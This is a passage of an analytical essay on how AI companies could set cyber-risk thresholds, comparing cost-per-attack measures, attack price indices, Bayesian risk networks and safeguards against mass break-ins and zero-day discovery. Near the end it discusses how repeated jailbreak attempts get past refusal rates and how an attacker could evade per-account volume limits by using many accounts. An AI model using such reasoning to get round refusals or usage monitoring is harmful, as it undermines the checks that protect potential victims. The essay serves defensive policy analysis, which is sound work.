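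A better model can even have a higher cost per success. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested three successive Claude models on a practice company network with deliberate weaknesses. The cost per confirmed finding rose from $2.68 with Opus 4.6 to $3.09 with Opus 4.7 and $3.63 with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 made 31 findings, compared with 27 for Opus 4.6, though the average cost per finding makes it look like the worse model. Its total cost was about $40 higher, or about $10 for each extra finding, perhaps because the extra findings were harder.

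The fall in cost also depends on the software that runs the model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on the same ten security tasks with several agent programs. The model completed all ten for $8.58 with OpenCode ($0.86 per success), but only five for $49.34 with the agent from the Cybench benchmark ($9.87 per success, more than eleven times as much). A company that tested its model with the worse program could find it well below a tenfold threshold, and an attacker could cross that threshold just by using the better one.

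The study of the practice network estimates that a junior tester would need 8–16 hours to do the same work. At $150 an hour, this comes to $1,200–2,400, which is 10 to 21 times the $112 that Opus 4.8 cost. The table repeats the calculation with other wages.

| Hourly wage | Cost of a human tester | Fall in cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $15 (a low-paid attacker) | $120–240 | 1.1- to 2.1-fold |
| $60 (as in the university trial by Lin and colleagues) | $480–960 | 4.3- to 8.5-fold |
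| $150 (the study's own figure) | $1,200–2,400 | 11- to 21-fold |
| $240 (about $500,000 a year, as in Google DeepMind's survey) | $1,920–3,840 | 17- to 34-fold |

The AI did the same work in every row, but the fall in cost crosses the tenfold threshold only in the last two. In principle, the wage should be what the attacker could earn by doing something else, which is far higher for a Google engineer than for a criminal with few other options. Google DeepMind used a single standard wage so that tests could be compared. But this gives the amount AI would save Google, which is probably more than it would save most criminals.

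### A price index for attacks

A company could average over many attacks instead of relying on one. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "basket of cyber goods" made up of typical attacks, modelled on the basket of food, rent and other purchases that statisticians use to measure inflation. Evaluators would price each attack with and without AI, combine the results into an index, and update the basket as attackers change their methods. The researchers have not published such an index.

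The weights can decide the result of any such index. For example, a basket might contain ordinary break-ins and zero-day attacks. AI cuts the cost of a break-in by 50%, from $1,000 to $500, and the cost of a zero-day attack by 98%, from $100,000 to $2,000. There are 95 break-ins for every five zero-day attacks, but the two types do equal damage overall.

| Weights | Weight of break-ins | Weight of zero-day attacks | Fall in the index |
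|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 95% | 5% | 2.1-fold |
| Damage to victims | 50% | 50% | 3.8-fold |
| Attackers' spending | 16% | 84% | 10.3-fold |

Statisticians weight consumer prices by spending because they want to know how much more or less people pay for the same purchases. Weighting attacks by spending would put the fall in cost in this example over a tenfold threshold, mainly because of a few expensive operations. If the threshold is meant to protect victims, weighting by damage makes more sense, but damage is much harder to measure.

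One extreme attack can greatly change the average cost. In the survey of Google's experts, the last stage of an attack, in which the intruder carries out the aim, cost an average of $525,000. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software update, the average was $16,500. Leaving out this one case lowers the average 32-fold, which is a larger drop than many models would cause.

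The choice of attacks can also bias the result. Rodriguez and colleagues selected types of attack that are common and severe, but also types that AI is likely to help with. That is reasonable for deciding what to test, but an index based on this selection would exaggerate the fall in costs, much as an inflation figure would come out too low if statisticians looked only at discounted goods.

Attackers also switch methods when prices change. Suppose there are three ways to break into a firm, each costing $1,000, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. With equal weights, the average cost falls by 30%, from $1,000 to $700. But every attacker can switch to the $100 method, so the cost of breaking in falls tenfold. If that method had cost $10,000 to begin with, the same tenfold fall would have saved attackers nothing, since they could already break in for $1,000. An index would be more accurate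 if it used the cost of the cheapest way to achieve each aim, such as access to a small firm's network. Evaluators would then have to estimate the cost of every plausible method, including ones that don't involve AI.

### How many more attacks?

A cost threshold is useful only if lower costs lead to more attacks, and where to set it depends on how many more. Suppose that when an attack becomes *r* times cheaper, the number of attacks multiplies by *r*ᵉ. Economists call the exponent *e* an elasticity. If *e* is 1, making an attack ten times cheaper leads to ten times as many attacks.

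Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most a doubling of attacks. If *e* is 0.3, the cost of an attack can fall tenfold before the number of attacks doubles. If *e* is 1, it can fall only twofold, and if *e* is 2, only 1.4-fold. OpenAI's old twofold figure and Google's old tenfold figure could therefore both have been right, for attackers who respond differently to a fall in cost.

Neither company published an estimate of this response. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote only that lower costs could "potentially" make severe attacks much more frequent, and cautioned that it was unclear how far reaching its thresholds would lead to harm.

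It is hard to estimate from market data how much attacks increase when they become cheaper. The average price of access to a hacked company fell by about two thirds between 2023 and 2026, and ransomware groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025. Dividing one change by the other would give a valid estimate only if the lower price caused the growth in attacks. But the growth in attacks may have lowered the price, because more people were breaking into companies and selling access.

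A better estimate would come from an event that suddenly changes attackers' costs but not their motives, such as a large cut in the price of a model or the release of a good free one. Researchers could count attacks on decoy machines before and after, as the Cambridge group did when police closed booter services. The estimate would probably differ for each kind of attack, since price may matter little to state attackers and was probably not the only thing that kept people from using booters. *e* may also not be constant, because costs may fall for a long time without effect until an attack becomes profitable.

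A ratio also doesn't show how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies state increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a tenfold fall in the cost of attacking power grids is an emergency, even though the same fall in the cost of spam is not.

### What a cost figure would have to report

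A company could still publish a cost measure that outsiders can check. For example, it might report that in November 2026, using a named agent program, its model completed 12 of 20 attempts to take over a small, undefended company network. Each success cost $140 in tokens, including those spent on failed attempts, and $90 in human work at $60 an hour. An expert without AI would have spent $1,200, and someone using the best free model would have spent $400. Readers could then calculate that the model made the attack 5.2 times cheaper than without AI and 1.7 times cheaper than with the best free model, and they could repeat the calculation with a different wage.

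The report would also have to list the parts of the attack that nobody tested, with a range for what they cost. Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds for treating risk as yes or no, and recommend probabilities. Suppose that in the $10,000 attack, the AI's part costs $80 and the rest could cost anything from $500 to $2,000, with every amount equally likely. The attack is then 4.8 to 17 times cheaper, with a 28% chance that it is at least ten times cheaper. A company could decide in advance what probability is high enough to act on, so that it wouldn't need to know whether the attack is 9.3 or 10 times cheaper.

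If the company combines several attacks into an index, it should publish the weights and the result for each attack, so that readers can tell whether a change comes from common break-ins or from one rare operation. It would also need to repeat the measurement regularly, because token prices may fall quickly. If they fall as fast for hacking as Epoch AI estimates for other tasks, the published cost of an attack that consists mostly of AI work will be double the actual cost within about three months.

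## How could one criterion cover both?

Measuring cost alone can miss a rare but dangerous flaw, and testing only for zero-days can miss cheap attacks that use known techniques. A rule that covers both hazards must either test for each separately or measure something they share, such as their likely damage.

### Tiers

The simplest design tests for the two hazards separately and ranks them. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the lower level by helping attackers do more of what they already do, and the higher level by developing zero-days or novel strategies. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to decide how many ordinary break-ins are as bad as one zero-day. The design covers both hazards only if the lower level requires real safeguards, which OpenAI's old Medium level did not.

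The ranking treats novelty as worse than scale, which may be wrong. A model that let criminals break into 100,000 small firms a year would stay in the lower tier, while one that found zero-days nobody ever used in an attack could reach the upper tier. A company could avoid this by setting separate levels and safeguards for scale and novelty. Anthropic has moved slightly in this direction. Jackson and colleagues report that it suggests novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as additional criteria in its compliance framework, which is separate from its main policy.

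### Scenarios and expected harm

Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, and for each one it describes a scenario and the abilities a model would need to bring it about. In the mass fraud scenario, AI runs a whole scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money. In the zero-day scenario, AI finds flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month on average to find. So the same list can include both cheap attacks and rare ones.

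This approach misses any threat that isn't on its list. Meta could easily add a scenario for mass break-ins at poorly protected companies, but it can't add attacks that nobody has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum suggests drawing scenarios from past disasters such as NotPetya, which helps more with known hazards than with new ones.

Google's threshold uses expected harm, which puts both hazards in the same unit. Suppose one model would lead to 20,000 extra break-ins a year, each doing $50,000 of damage, for a total of $1 billion. Another would create a 1% chance each year of an attack as bad as NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, a tenth as much, but a tiered framework would probably still rank it higher.

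An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. A company could use both measures, limiting added harm to $500 million in an average year and the chance of a $10 billion disaster to 0.5% a year. The break-in model would exceed the first limit and the zero-day model the second. Someone would still have to estimate each model's average harm and chance of disaster.

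### How a Bayesian network works

Jackson and colleagues propose making such estimates with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first node's state.

Their example begins with a broad threshold, which is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope or changes the threat dramatically. They divide this into parts, including exploit development, password theft and social engineering (manipulating people). They then divide phishing, a form of social engineering, into variables that someone could measure or estimate, such as how convincing the messages are, who the attackers are, what share of messages the defences detect and how quickly defenders adapt. The growth in phishing is a node with four possible states, whose probabilities may depend on how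 easily attackers can get AI tools and how well detection works.

The following invented figures show how such a network connects a model's ability to losses.

| | Model helps little | Model helps a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Campaigns per group each year | 100 | 200 |
| Share of campaigns that succeed | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $300 million |

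If evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model helps a lot, the expected loss is

0.7 × $50 million + 0.3 × $300 million = $125 million.

Multiplying the average number of groups by the average number of campaigns, and so on, would give only $97 million. That figure is too low because the numbers of groups, campaigns and successes all rise together when the model helps a lot. The network accounts for this by making all three depend on the same node.

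Now suppose that a model that helps a lot passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one that helps little passes 20% of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it helps a lot rises from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

and the expected loss rises to about $215 million. If better spam filters then halve the success rate, the loss falls to about $107 million. A real network would have many more nodes, and software would update them all whenever new evidence came in.

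Evidence can include expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from real cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. The estimate then has less influence as real data accumulate. For example, an expert's estimate of a 1% success rate might count as 200 campaigns with two successes. If investigators then record 800 real campaigns with 16 successes, the combined estimate is 18 out of 1,000, or 1.8%.

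Analysts can also change one node at a time to see which matters most, or start from a surge in phishing and work backwards to its likely causes. But a network goes out of date unless someone keeps revising it, including its arrows. Its data may also be biased, especially if they come from security companies. Analysts could test the network by giving it only the data from before a real incident, such as the 2025 extortion campaign, and checking whether it predicts that incident. Even a network that passed this test would not show how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

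### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is the most detailed attempt so far to put numbers into such networks. Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and others, many of them at the research group SaferAI, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In each model, yearly harm is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

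For example, to model ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They estimated how many were groups of about ten people, attacked companies of this size, both stole and locked files, and got in by exploiting a software flaw. That left ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. Three ways of estimating each group's yearly attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and they settled on 200.

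For the chance of success, they multiplied the probabilities of nine steps, such as getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%). Each step has at least an even chance, but the whole attack succeeds only 6.4% of the time. The average victim loses about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery costs. Without significant help from AI, the yearly harm is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

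Modest help at each step can also compound. If AI made each of the nine steps 10% more likely to succeed, the whole attack would succeed about 15% of the time, more than twice as often as without that help.

To estimate what AI changes, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given level. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, giving estimates before and after a group discussion. The link between the benchmarks and real attacks is sometimes weak. For example, the researchers used performance on Cybench as a proxy for skill at ransom negotiations, partly because Cybench includes cryptography tasks.

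The human experts gave estimates for only one model, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers then sampled values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times by computer to produce a range for the total harm.

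With the best AI of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine models, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but the researchers think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates. No single factor explained the increases across all the models. If that is right, a threshold based only on the number of attacks, or only on their quality, will miss part of the risk.

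The estimates are far too uncertain for anyone to enforce a precise limit. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied yearly harm of between $9 million and $1.7 billion (a 90% range) with the AI of October 2025. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance that each step succeeds, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed with each other most about these quantities, and a threshold for cheap attacks depends heavily on them.

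The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume attackers have full access to the AI, and they leave out new defences. The AI of October 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so their other case, in which AI can solve every task, is probably a better guide to today's models. In that case, the 90% range for the same ransomware attacks is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

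Relying on experts to assess rare dangers is not unusual. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates to assess nuclear power plants. The paper predicts that tests of AI, including uplift trials, will eventually replace some of this judgement.

### Two test cases

Suppose one model can break into many companies for about $50 each, as the hacker's agents did with online shops in autumn 2026, but only with known techniques. Another, like GPT-6 Astra, finds zero-days in hardened systems.

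| Design | Cheap attacks with known techniques | Zero-days in hardened systems | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Counts in the lower tier | Counts in the upper tier | Whether AI removed a real bottleneck, and how well defended the targets were |
| Outcome scenarios | Counts only if the list includes mass break-ins | Counts if the list includes zero-days | Whether the model can carry out the whole scenario |
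| Expected harm | Counts if the losses add up to enough | Counts if misuse is likely or damaging enough | Victims' losses, attacks that would have happened anyway, and the chance of a disaster |
| Probabilistic risk model | Counts if the estimated risk is above the limit | Counts only in part, unless someone adds a suitable scenario | Real numbers of attackers and attempts, and estimates for attacks without precedent |

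The last entry for zero-days reflects an assumption in the ransomware model, which is that attackers have already found a company with a suitable flaw. If a zero-day let them in every time, that step's chance of success would rise from 60% to 100%, and yearly harm would rise from $102 million to only about $171 million. The main advantage of a zero-day is that it also works on companies that have installed every patch. The model would capture this only if someone raised the number of attempts or added a new scenario. A wholly new kind of attack has no record to start from, and the researchers say it would need a different method.

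Tiers need the least evidence, so they are the most practical trigger for now. A risk model is more useful as a check on the tiers. If the estimated harm from cheap attacks exceeds that from the upper tier's hazards, a company has reason to strengthen the lower tier's safeguards, even if the exact figures are unreliable.

### Matching safeguards to the hazard

The two hazards also call for different safeguards. Someone running a mass campaign has to use a model thousands of times, which gives its developer many chances to notice the attacks. The hacker who attacked 1,200 websites in about three weeks averaged about 400 a week. If a developer blocked any account that attacked more than ten unrelated organisations a week, the hacker would have needed about 40 accounts. The developer would have to exempt security companies with many clients, which would mean checking who they are.

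A limit like this does little against a model that can find rare flaws. Astra's attack on a browser involved a single target, and anyone who obtains a working exploit can reuse it without going back to the model. Refusals have a similar weakness. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. That may be enough for an attacker who needs one exploit, but one who needs help at every step of a thousand break-ins would be interrupted constantly. Restricting who can use the most advanced abilities is therefore more important for zero-days.

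OpenAI uses both approaches. It restricts access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend that access from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI uses more context when monitoring them. OpenAI has also worked on safeguards that track a user across conversations, which should help against mass campaigns because each request may look harmless by itself. Anthropic also reserves Mythos for approved organisations.

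OpenAI's stated aims for Astra still give priority to preventing the rarer hazard. It wants to stop people from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. It does not mention mass attacks on weak targets or a limit on how many organisations one account can attack. The safeguards it has used for High models since February presumably still cover some of these attacks.

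The earlier example of two models shows why both kinds of safeguard matter. If limits on volume prevented 30% of the extra break-ins, they would save $300 million a year. Restricted access would save an average of only $90 million a year if it prevented 90% of the zero-day attacks, but it would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%.

Neither safeguard works on a model that people have already downloaded. Before release, a developer can try to remove dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as one option but warns that many safeguards need more research. After release, defenders have to rely on measures such as patching, which helps against both hazards. OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days that Astra found during testing to the software's maintainers so they could fix them. But patches also help attackers, so finding flaws faster will protect people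 only if they also install the patches faster.
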